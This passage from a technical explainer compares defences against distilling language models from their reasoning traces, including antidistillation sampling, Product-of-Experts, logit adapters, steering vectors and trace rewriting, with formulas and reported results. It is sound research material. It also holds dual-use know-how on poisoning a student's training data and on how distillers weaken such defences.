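Other distillers tried to undo the perturbation. Lee and colleagues had tested this by training a small network on 16,670 pairs of clean and altered probabilities. It recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting student agreed with the original model only 22% of the time. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) developed a more general version in *D-DAE*. According to *QUEEN* (2024), which tests a range of attacks and defences, *D-DAE* uses one set of models to identify the owner's defence and a generative model to turn the altered outputs back into normal ones. A distiller could produce training data for both steps by applying known defences to its own classifier. In one of *QUEEN*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, students made this way scored between about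 65% and 87%, depending on the defence, which shows that altered probabilities can still be useful to a distiller.

A distiller can also try to cancel part of the perturbation by averaging. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack that submits several slightly altered versions of each image and averages the outputs. Orekondy and colleagues had tested prediction poisoning against a similar attack that used random cropping and flipping, and their defence still worked. Averaging should work better when the perturbation varies unpredictably between versions than when it shifts every output in the same direction.

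Recent work disagrees on how much of the protection remains. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still describes carefully designed perturbations as strong protection, though it notes that they may need more computation and careful tuning to keep the model useful. *Neural Honeytrace* instead proposes watermarking, which helps an owner prove that somebody copied its model but doesn't prevent copying. The survey's assessment is hard to reconcile with the Black-Box Dissector results, at least for a distiller who can work from the top class alone.

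### Why text is different

A language model is in effect a classifier that runs once per token, with the whole vocabulary as its classes. When a service returns only text, the distiller sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities, like someone training on a classifier's labels alone. Perturbations that change the probabilities but not the chosen tokens therefore can't affect the distiller.

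The owner must therefore change the words themselves, which the evaluator also grades. When an image classifier returns one wrong label, its other answers don't change, but a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so one altered word in a reasoning trace can influence every later step and the final answer.

Text gives the owner some freedom to change the output that labels don't. "Sparrow" and "wren" are different answers, but "so" and "thus" are often interchangeable. Mazeika and colleagues describe an early attempt to use this freedom in machine translation, by Wallace, Stern and Song, who generated several candidate translations and released the one that would most disrupt a student's training. Antidistillation sampling makes a similar choice at every token.

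## How does antidistillation sampling poison a language model's text?

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) shifts a model's next-token distribution towards tokens that would harm a student trained on its output and away from tokens that would help the student. Savani and colleagues designed the method to keep students from gaining anything from the traces while hardly reducing the teacher's own accuracy.

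To do this, the owner must estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student. Most of the method is a way to make those estimates with little compute.

### How much harm would one token do?

The owner doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a proxy student, as in prediction poisoning. It also picks a task to protect and collects examples of good reasoning on it. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of their training problems and had the teacher write traces for them. The loss ℓ(θ) measures how poorly a proxy with parameters θ predicts these traces.

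Now suppose that a distiller trains the proxy on a single token x. Training makes x more probable by moving the parameters a small step, of size η, in the direction that raises log p(x):

θ⁺ = θ + η · ∇log p(x)

The harm done by x is the resulting change in the loss on the protected task:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, training on x has made the proxy worse at the task, so the owner would like to release x. If Δ(x) is negative, training on x has improved the proxy.

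As with prediction poisoning, the direct calculation is too slow for a language model, because it takes a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. For a Qwen model writing the five million tokens of the running example, that is about 760 billion training steps. Savani and colleagues get around this by making the step very small. The change in loss, divided by η, then approaches an inner product:

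Δ(x) / η → ⟨ ∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(x) ⟩

An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the results. Here ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and ∇log p(x) is the direction training on x would push the proxy. Their inner product is positive when the two point broadly the same way.

A toy proxy might have only two parameters, with ∇ℓ = (2, 1). If the next word could be "so", "then" or "now", and training on these words would push the proxy in the directions (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −2), then the inner products with ∇ℓ are −1, +2 and 0. Training on "so" would therefore help the student, "then" would harm it, and "now" would make no difference.

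Gradient redirection, the classifier defence by Mazeika and colleagues, uses the same quantity, which they write as Gz, with the target direction z set to ∇ℓ. Their method uses it to change the probabilities a classifier publishes, whereas antidistillation sampling changes which words a language model outputs.

### Getting every estimate from two runs

An inner product doesn't depend on the order of its two vectors, so the same number measures how fast the loss rises when the proxy trains on x and how fast log p(x) rises when the proxy moves in the direction ∇ℓ, which makes the proxy worse at the task. The second rate is much easier to calculate, because a single run of the proxy gives the log-probabilities of all tokens.

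The owner makes two copies of the proxy. One has moved slightly towards a higher loss and the other slightly towards a lower loss. It runs both on the text so far and compares them:

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ − ε∇ℓ) ] / 2ε

The hat denotes an approximation, and ε sets how far the copies move. In effect, ADS favours tokens that a slightly worse student is more likely to write than a slightly better one.

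Suppose the toy proxy gives "so", "then" and "now" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and ε is 0.01. The worse copy gives 0.495, 0.255 and 0.250, and the better copy gives 0.505, 0.245 and 0.250. Subtracting the better copy's log-probabilities from the worse copy's and dividing by 2ε, or 0.02, gives −1, +2 and 0, the same values as before.

The owner needs to compute ∇ℓ only once, before the model starts writing. Each token then requires one run of the teacher and two of the proxy. Models usually run in low-precision arithmetic, so if ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the copies. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes poor. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01. They also tried calculating the inner product exactly, which protected the traces about as well but made sampling around eight times slower.

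### The sampling rule

The teacher's own preferences and the harm estimates come together in one formula:

released probability of x ∝ exp( (1/τ) · log p(x) + λ · Δ̂(x) )

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability, and ∝ means the owner rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature τ is a standard setting that makes a model more predictable below 1 and more random above 1. The perturbation strength λ sets how much the harm estimates count, and at λ = 0 the formula is ordinary sampling.

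Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.70, "then" 0.20 and "now" 0.10. The harm estimates are −1, +2 and 0, as in the toy example, and the temperature is 1. With λ = 0.1, the weight of "then" becomes 0.20 × e^0.2 = 0.244 and the weight of "so" becomes 0.70 × e^−0.1 = 0.633. After rescaling, the probabilities are as follows.

| λ | "so" | "then" | "now" | KL divergence from the clean distribution |
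|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.008 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.24 nats |

(The KL divergence here is the sum of released × log(released / clean), which is large when the altered model favours words that the clean model finds unlikely.)

With λ = 0.1, "so" appears slightly less often, and a reader would probably not notice. But small shifts add up over a long text. If every position in a 1,000-token trace moved by 0.008 nats, the whole trace would be 8 nats from the clean distribution. With λ = 0.5, the most likely word changes. That is harmless if the candidates are "so" and "then", but if they are the digits 6 and 8, the same formula causes the teacher to make an arithmetic mistake.

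The formula also doesn't rule out absurd words, because it adds λΔ̂ to the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. A token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can still be sampled if its harm estimate is high enough.

### What the original experiments found

Savani and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into a Qwen model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. They tested on GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

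Students usually learn less from a weaker teacher, so ADS had to hurt the student more than other ways of weakening the teacher would. The main comparison was with temperature sampling, which raises τ until the teacher's accuracy falls by the same amount. On GSM8K, when ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. Temperature sampling didn't hurt the student at all for the same drop in the teacher's accuracy. On MATH and MMLU, ADS also lowered the student's accuracy while reducing the teacher's relatively little.

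In a talk on the paper, Savani and colleagues said that when the teacher lost five points, the student lost roughly 10, 20 and 3 points across the three benchmarks. They attributed the smallest loss to that task being hard for models of academic scale. If the effect does shrink on tasks that students find hard, ADS would offer little protection in a treaty evaluation, which would probably use such tasks.

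Another baseline, permutation sampling, tests whether the harm estimates matter or whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. The owner computes the estimates as usual, then shuffles them among the tokens and flips some of their signs at random, which keeps the size of the disturbance but destroys the information in it. ADS did better than this baseline, so the estimates do carry information about particular tokens.

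In one comparison by Savani and colleagues, ordinary traces improved the student by about 30 points, and ADS traces left it about six points worse than no training. The second figure depends heavily on how one measures the untrained student. Savani and colleagues gave theirs worked examples in the prompt, because it scored very low without them. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured only 0.76% on GSM8K for the same Llama model before training. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, report 43.5%. A student that scores 35% after training on poisoned traces is about 34 points above the first baseline and 8.5 points below the second.

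### Do other groups get the same results?

Both groups ran ADS with the same teacher, proxy and student as in the original paper, but their results differ. Allouah and colleagues found strong protection against a student that trains on the traces as it receives them. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. A distiller that gives more weight to the useful traces recovers much of the lost accuracy, as a later section explains.

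Dao and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When the teacher's accuracy was about 89%, a student trained on ADS traces scored 60.5%, compared with 57.5% for one trained on ordinary temperature-sampled traces. The student's accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so this result is not evidence that ADS either helped the student or protected the teacher. When the teacher's accuracy was 79%, the ADS student still scored 50.8%.

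Allouah and colleagues ran ADS at a temperature of 0.6, as the original paper did, while Dao and colleagues used 0.9 or higher and smaller values of λ. Both groups were also proposing their own methods, so neither is a disinterested judge of ADS. But an owner hoping to gain nine points of protection by giving up one point of accuracy should be cautious, since Dao and colleagues tested that mild range and found no protection.

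Estimates of the extra computation also vary. Savani and colleagues estimate that ADS roughly doubles the computation, because running a proxy half the teacher's size twice takes about as much as running the teacher once more. Dao and colleagues measured a similar slowdown, from 829 tokens per second to 465. However, each batch of 64 replies took about three and a half times as long, 89 seconds instead of 26. Together, these figures imply that the ADS model wrote about twice as many tokens per reply. Peak memory also nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 gigabytes, which would matter in an enclave with little spare memory.

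### Does the harm reach a student the owner has never seen?

ADS picks tokens to harm the proxy, but the distiller trains a different model. The main experiment tested whether the harm carries over, since the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model. Savani and colleagues also tried a smaller proxy, and groups of models that were all Qwen or all Llama, with broadly similar results.

During training, the student's loss fell on the poisoned traces, so the student was learning to imitate them, but the loss rose on the held-out problems. This is what one would expect if the traces were learnable but misleading, and it happened in a student that had played no part in choosing the tokens.

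Dao and colleagues added two more students, a Gemma model and Qwen2.5-3B. As they raised the strength of ADS, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 65%, while the Llama student lost 22 points, the Gemma student nine and the Qwen student 23. The Qwen student was the same model as the ADS proxy but lost only one point more than the Llama student, which suggests that the owner gains little by guessing the distiller's model correctly.

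There is weaker evidence that the harm carries over to a different task. The harm estimates come from ∇ℓ, which the owner computes for the task it wants to protect. Dao and colleagues trained students on MMLU traces and tested them on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Students of the ADS teacher scored 23.1%, 27.5%, 29.6% and 31.2% as the strength of ADS rose, so they did better when the poisoning was stronger. These scores are low and noisy, and students of temperature-sampled teachers ranged from 22% to 31%. Still, the results show no sign that the protection carried over to GPQA.

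This matters in a secret evaluation, because the owner isn't allowed to see the questions and has to guess which examples to use for ∇ℓ. A program inside the enclave could compute ∇ℓ from the evaluator's questions, but it would first need the clean model to generate traces for some of them.

The experiments used only models with between one and seven billion parameters, so they did not test whether a small proxy can reliably predict how a rival laboratory's far larger student would behave.

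### What the strength setting means

The effect of a given λ depends on the set-up. If ∇ℓ is twice as long, the harm estimates double, and half the λ has the same effect. So groups have used very different values. Dao and colleagues used values from about 0.016 to 0.040. Javaheri and colleagues, whose proxy was twice the size of their teacher, called 0.0316 low, 0.05 medium and 0.18 high. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) used 0.0868 because it gave the best results in that set-up.

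A value of λ that preserves the teacher's accuracy with one proxy can greatly reduce it with another. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the three-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family and kept λ at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%. Lowering λ to 0.027 brought it back to 82%. Two treaty parties would therefore have to agree on the proxy, the held-out examples, ε and the temperature as well as λ, or else agree on a limit for something they can measure directly, such as the KL divergence from the clean distribution.

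### What the text looks like

The published ADS traces get stranger as the strength rises. In one sample, from a setting where the teacher still scored 82% on GSM8K, the model correctly calculates that Betty needs $5 more for a wallet, then adds a garbled line about "Stingy Betty". In another, at about 71%, the reasoning is filled with the word "fiber" and includes a claim that the model can only help with a type of web request. The model then solves the problem without trouble after the reasoning ends. At 28%, the trace is mostly fragments of English and Chinese.

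Other researchers report similar problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a less conspicuous defence, shows an ADS trace that reads normally for a few sentences and then repeats one random character over and over. Dao and colleagues describe correct answers with incoherent reasoning, which they call "anti-distillation hacking". Accuracy figures look good in such cases because the final answer is still correct.

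Dao and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of GSM8K traces from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right. ADS traces scored 96 when the teacher's accuracy was 89%, 88 at 85%, 65 at 79% and 37 at 66%. This loss of fluency is a serious problem for an evaluation, since nobody can check the grading against a page of repeated characters.

Junk of this kind also offers weak protection, because a distiller can spot a trace that consists of one repeated word and leave it out. If some of the student's losses come from such traces, those losses are poor evidence of how well ADS poisons text that still looks like reasoning.

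### Product-of-Experts

Allouah and colleagues proposed a simpler rule that avoids much of this damage. They derived it from a mathematical game between an owner who alters outputs and a distiller who responds. Their rule measures the value of a token to a distiller by how much more likely the teacher finds it than the proxy student does:

v(x) = log p_T(x) − log p_P(x)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability and p_P is the proxy's. A token that the teacher expects and the proxy doesn't is probably something the proxy has yet to learn. The owner lowers the probability of each token according to this value:

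released probability of x ∝ p_T(x) · exp( −γ · v(x) ) = p_T(x)^(1−γ) · p_P(x)^γ

The result is a weighted geometric average of the two models' probabilities, which is why the method is called Product-of-Experts (PoE). Sampling uses only the teacher at γ = 0 and only the proxy at γ = 1.

In the earlier example, the teacher gave "so", "then" and "now" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the proxy gave them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. With γ = 0.65, the value Allouah and colleagues used on GSM8K, PoE releases probabilities of about 0.58, 0.24 and 0.19. "So" is still the most likely word. ADS raised "then" because it would mislead the student, while PoE raises "now" the most because that is where the proxy's probability most exceeds the teacher's.

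ADS favors text that teaches a student the wrong thing, while PoE favors text close to what the student would already generate. The higher the probability a student assigns to a token, the less training on that token changes it, so PoE text leaves the student with less to learn.

The averaging can make the correct continuation unlikely at difficult steps. Suppose only two continuations are possible, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.90 while the proxy gives it 0.10. With γ = 0.65, the correct continuation is sampled only about 34% of the time. PoE interferes most where the teacher has knowledge that the proxy lacks, and tests of frontier models consist largely of such steps.

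The table shows what Allouah and colleagues measured, with students that trained on the traces as received. Generation time is relative to ordinary sampling.

| Test | Sampling | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 87.2% | 57% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 1.64× |
| MATH | Ordinary | 61.8% | 15% | 1.00× |
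| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9% | 3.85× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9% | 2.33× |

ADS protects a little better on GSM8K, and the two are level on MATH. PoE takes much less compute because it runs one proxy once per token, while ADS runs two copies. It also needs no gradient and no held-out examples, so the owner doesn't have to guess what the evaluator's questions will be about. γ is also less sensitive than λ to a change of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues switched to the smaller proxy and left γ at 0.65, the teacher's accuracy slipped to 78%, whereas the same switch cut the ADS teacher's accuracy to 21%.

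Allouah and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how well a reader could follow each trace, from 1 to 5, based on whether its steps were identifiable, relevant and checkable. PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both tests, and its scores stayed close to the ordinary teacher's. To check Claude's scores, a person rated 30 of the traces without knowing which method had produced them. The two sets of ratings differed by 0.4 points on average.

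A readable trace can still misrepresent how the clean model works. PoE traces are often much shorter than the clean model's because the method removes most of the hesitation, repetition and double-checking. In one sample problem about how many countries four people had visited, the clean model calculates each number in turn and then checks them, while the PoE trace restates the relationships and gives all the numbers in a single sentence. In another, PoE takes a different mathematical route to the answer. An evaluator studying how the clean model plans or corrects itself would find less evidence in these traces, and might not realise that anything was missing.

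### Conflict-aware logit adapters

ADS and PoE both need a proxy running alongside the teacher for the whole evaluation. Dao and colleagues moved the proxy's part of the work into training. Their method, conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA), attaches a small extra network to the teacher and leaves the teacher itself unchanged. At each position, this adapter reads the teacher's internal state and produces a correction for every token. The correction is added to the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

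z(x) = z_clean(x) + δ · A(x)

Here A(x) is the adapter's correction and δ, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The term δ·A(x) plays the same role as λΔ̂(x) in ADS. If the adapter produced corrections of −0.5, +1 and 0 for "so", "then" and "now", then δ = 1 would give the same odds as λ = 0.5 in the earlier table, and δ = 0.2 the same odds as λ = 0.1. Unlike ADS, CALA has already learned its corrections, so it doesn't need to run a proxy while generating text.

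Dao and colleagues trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics questions with answers from the teacher. Training balances two objectives. For the protection objective, they move a proxy student a small step in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher, then train the adapter to pull the teacher's probabilities towards the worsened proxy's predictions. They give more weight to positions where the worsened proxy is unsure, since the text can change more there without breaking.

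To keep the outputs useful, they train the adapter to stay close to both the teacher's clean distribution and the predictions from a middle layer of the teacher, which they regard as a smoother guide to fluent writing. Both objectives use only the 50 most likely tokens, to keep the adapter from promoting the kind of junk that appears in ADS traces.

The two objectives often pull in different directions, and a fixed balance between them can let one cancel the other. Dao and colleagues adjust the balance at every training step. If g_u is the gradient for usefulness and g_a the gradient for protection, the adapter's update is

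g_u + c · g_a, with c = max( 0, κ − ⟨g_u, g_a⟩ / ‖g_a‖² )

The fraction measures how much of the protective step the usefulness step already contains. Dao and colleagues set κ to 0.5, so c is 0.2 when the fraction is 0.3, 0.5 when the two gradients are unrelated, and 0.9 when they conflict and the fraction is −0.4. To a first approximation, every update therefore makes at least half as much progress on protection as a purely protective step would.

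The table shows the GSM8K results, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the teacher's accuracy, then the student's, then the fluency rating of the traces.

| Setting | ADS | CALA |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.2% / 60.5% / 96 | 89.4% / 56.1% / 98 |
| Second | 84.5% / 56.3% / 88 | 83.0% / 52.2% / 94 |
| Third | 79.1% / 50.8% / 65 | 79.9% / 47.7% / 88 |
| Strongest | 66.3% / 40.4% / 37 | 68.2% / 39.2% / 79 |

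CALA protects a few points better than ADS at the first three settings, and its traces are far more readable at the stronger ones. The ordinary teacher scored 89%, and a student trained on its traces scored about 57.5%. But when CALA lowered the student's score by about ten points, the teacher's also fell by nearly ten. At the mildest setting, where the teacher lost nothing, the student scored only 1.4 points below one trained on ordinary traces, which is within the variation between runs. The gaps between the methods were even smaller on MATH and MMLU.

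CALA took 31.5 seconds per batch, compared with 25.8 for the unaltered teacher and 89.2 for ADS, and it used almost no extra memory. However, the owner has to train the adapter beforehand, and in an enclave evaluation the other side would want to know what the adapter does. Setting δ to 0 recovers the original teacher exactly.

Dao and colleagues also checked by hand whether the reasoning in the altered traces was sound. They took 50 GSM8K problems, with both teachers at about 79% accuracy, and hid which method had produced each trace. They counted a trace as valid if its steps were correct and complete and led to the stated answer. CALA produced 36 valid traces and ADS 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Among traces with a correct final answer, the reasoning was invalid in six of 42 for CALA and nine of 40 for ADS. The audit didn't include the unaltered teacher, so it can't show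 how many of those flaws the perturbation caused. An evaluator reading an altered trace would also be unable to tell whether the perturbation had caused a flaw.

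## What other ways are there to release text that teaches less?

ADS and Product-of-Experts adjust every next-token distribution while the model writes. Other methods change the model beforehand, edit its traces after it finishes, or hold back part of the output. Some leave the text fit for training but mark it so that the owner can later show that someone trained on it.

### Retraining the last layer

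Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain a small part of the teacher. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token. Li and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and fine-tune this layer to minimise

L_task − λ · KL(teacher ‖ proxy)

L_task is the ordinary training loss on correct answers, which keeps the teacher accurate. The KL term, averaged over several fixed proxy students, rewards the teacher for writing words to which the proxies assign low probability. It applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer should stay intact. If a model doesn't mark off its reasoning, Li and colleagues find the final answer by searching for phrases such as "The answer is".

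In the earlier example, the teacher gave "so", "then" and "now" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the proxy gave them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.10 nats. It would rise to 0.69 if the teacher always wrote "so", and to 1.39 if it always wrote "then" or always wrote "now". Training on the KL term alone would therefore push the model away from the word the proxy rates most likely, and only L_task counters this.

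Product-of-Experts moves the same probabilities the opposite way, towards the proxy. DOGe relies on surprising text being hard to imitate. But surprising tokens also change a student the most during training, so DOGe protects the model only if those tokens don't help the student. Unlike DOGe, ADS estimates directly whether tokens help the student.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They report that the teacher kept its accuracy or improved while the student's accuracy fell drastically. Other groups had worse results with DOGe. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the rewriting method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy too. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model rated the quality of DOGe's traces 2.40 on average, compared with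 4.01 for the original traces.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, applied DOGe to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. The model's average reply to 20 maths problems grew from 247 tokens to 1,465, and many replies ended in endless repetition. At the highest strength the teacher could tolerate, a student trained on the unfiltered replies still reached 91% accuracy, because the early part of each reply was sound. Both groups were promoting their own methods, but they found the same kind of damage in different teachers.

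DOGe adds no computation per token, and an owner can switch it off by putting the original layer back. Since only one layer changes, two parties could also confirm that the rest of the weights match the clean model. However, changing DOGe's strength means training the layer again.

### Blurring the probabilities

A distiller who receives token probabilities as well as text needs a different defence. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, start from a measure of what the probabilities give away. If X is the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's scores for every token, they try to reduce

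I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

The left side, called conditional mutual information, is how much the scores reveal about the preceding text, beyond what the next token reveals. Suppose "so" is the right next word in two different passages. The teacher gives "so", "then" and "now" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in one passage, and 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 in the other. A student trained on text sees "so" both times, while one trained on probabilities also learns that "then" would have suited the first passage and "now" the second. If the scores revealed only the correct token, the measure would be zero, and a distiller with probabilities would be no better off than one with text.

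Fang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and multiply its scores by a learned matrix. They prove that no matrix can increase the measure, but the proof also covers a matrix that leaves the scores unchanged, so the protection has to come from how they train the matrix. The training raises the score of the correct token and turns the gradient that a proxy student would receive as far as possible from its original direction, much as prediction poisoning did for classifiers. A full matrix for the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen models would hold about 23 billion numbers, more than many entire models have.

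They report that the method weakened four distillation algorithms on three datasets without hurting the teacher's accuracy. The method affects an evaluation only if the evaluator asks for probabilities, perhaps to check how confident the model is. Even if it worked perfectly, a distiller could still train on the teacher's text.

### Steering the model into a strange style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay try to spoil the style of the model's reasoning by altering its internal state while it writes. They build on Lippmann and Yang's finding that distilled models improve largely by copying the style of their teacher's reasoning.

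The first of the four chosen styles, "scratchpad", is a stream of informal notes. The second, "jargon", replaces plain words with dense technical ones. In the third, "distractor", the model discusses an unrelated problem before turning to the real one. In the fourth, "dead-end", it follows a wrong method to a wrong number, notices the mistake and starts again.

The owner prepares each style in advance:

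1. It collects 200 problems and has the model answer each one normally and again in the chosen style.
2. It records the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and averages them over each reply.
3. It subtracts the normal average from the styled one. The result, averaged over all the problems, is a direction called a steering vector.

When the model later answers a suspected distiller, the owner adds the vector to the activations at a few layers:

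x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · v̂

Here x is the activation, ‖x‖ is its length, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used α between 0.03 and 0.10, so the added vector was 3 to 10% as long as the activation. The injection stops after 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the style, because without a limit the distractor style rambles indefinitely.

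With the four styles mixed evenly, three of the four students lost about 9 to 11% of accuracy on GSM8K. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7%. The distractor style alone reduced accuracy far more, by up to 32% for a Qwen2.5 student, although the teacher scored higher on GSM8K in this style than in the other three. On harder competition problems, the dead-end style hurt most students more than any other style did. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

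Making all the steering vectors took under five minutes, and the steered model wrote as many tokens per second as the normal one, though its replies were about a quarter longer. Only 0.5% of its replies got stuck in repetition loops, compared with 4.5% for DOGe and 10.4% for ADS on the same teacher. Strong steering can still make an answer wrong. In one example, the model rounded 50 minutes to 0.83 of an hour and calculated babysitting pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

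The method is meant for a public service that steers only its replies to flagged users. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that it did little when half or fewer of the training replies were steered and became clearly effective at around 75%, so the service needs a detector that rarely misses. An evaluation doesn't need a detector, because the model's owner knows who will receive the transcripts and can steer all 5,000. But a reader of a dead-end transcript sees the model repeatedly get the answer wrong before getting it right, and the owner planted those mistakes.

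### Rewriting the finished trace

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have a second language model rewrite each trace. At first they told the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the final answer. They then had another model search for a better instruction over five rounds. In each round, they scored every candidate by rewriting 100 GSM8K traces, training three small proxy students on them and measuring how much accuracy the students lost. The winning instruction was to write the reasoning in an esoteric, formal and densely technical vocabulary that a non-specialist couldn't follow, with no mention of distillation.

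The teacher was the same seven-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues used for ADS, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rewrote its traces. The table gives the accuracy of students trained on the original traces, the rewritten traces, or only the final answers.

| Test | Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
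| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These students learned little more from the rewritten traces than from the bare answers, yet an evaluator would still have a full argument to read. The language model that judged trace quality scored the rewritten traces 3.83, not far below the originals' 4.01. This is a much better tradeoff than ADS or DOGe achieved in the same tests, though nobody asked human evaluators whether they could follow the jargon.

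These drops overstate the protection. In Dao and colleagues' tests, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored far more than 8.6% before any training, so it may have lost an ability it already had. A distiller that tests its student will notice the loss and discard the student, so the owner benefits only from the improvement that the distiller fails to get.

A stronger rewriter makes the text teach much less. When Ma and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2% on GSM8K, and with a 20-billion-parameter one it scored 23.6%. With gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter, the student fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. The owner of a frontier model could therefore use the model itself as the rewriter, but would have to generate everything roughly twice.

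Jargon alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Ma and colleagues also told the teacher to use the same technical vocabulary from the start when solving the problems, and students trained on those traces came within 3% of the normal score. They attribute the damage to writing good reasoning first and degrading it afterwards. The teacher, which had seven billion parameters, may also have mostly ignored the style instruction.

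A more mathematical approach changed the tokens of each trace along the gradient that would most raise a proxy student's loss. It needed far more computation than the written instruction and gave less protection.

Two other methods make smaller edits. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) introduces a method called PART, which exploits a difference between reading an argument and producing one. A small model trained for this purpose removes the self-talk from each trace and moves each intermediate result ahead of the working that leads to it. For example, it might change "four entrees at $20 each, so $80" to "the entrees cost $80, because there are four at $20 each".

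A reader loses almost nothing when a text states a number before the calculation that produces it. A student trained on such text would learn to state the number before working it out, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. According to Ma and colleagues, PART preserves meaning better than ADS or DOGe but has a limited effect on students.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes TARS, a method that only deletes sentences from a trace. It builds on evidence that a few sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on what follows. These are often plans or doubts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". TARS finds them from the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the network repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much of this attention it gets from much later ones. It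 deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks. It never deletes the set-up of the problem or the final answer.

As k rose from 5 to 30 in tests of TARS, students generally did worse on three sets of maths problems, and deleting anchors hurt them more than deleting random sentences. However, the smallest student didn't do meaningfully worse on MATH, perhaps because it scored so low to begin with. TARS didn't reduce students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, although the paper's abstract lists that test among the method's successes.

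Deleting more sentences also lowers the quality of the text. On MATH, a language model rated the quality of the original traces 4.62 out of 5, traces with up to 5 deletions 4.34, and traces with up to 30 deletions 2.56. On GSM8K, where the traces are shorter, the rating fell from 4.89 to 1.06. The deletions also remove doubts and self-checks, which are much of what an evaluator would look for in a trace.

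All three methods edit copies of the transcripts, so the grader can still score the originals. But rewriting can change the content. Ma and colleagues' teacher scored about three points higher on GSM8K after rewriting, because the larger model that rewrote its answers had corrected some of its mistakes.

### Withholding the reasoning

An owner can also release less. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared this with two other defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied nine versions of the defences to the same stored replies and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result, so differences between the students don't come from the teacher answering better in one run than another.

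In three of the versions, another model paraphrased the replies, more freely each time. In three more, Jiang replaced a share of the replies with convincing wrong ones that the teacher wrote on request. The last three removed the reasoning or cut replies off at a fixed length. The table gives the students' scores on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval+) and 80 conversations that a language model marked out of 10 (MT-Bench).

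| What the student trained on | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 |
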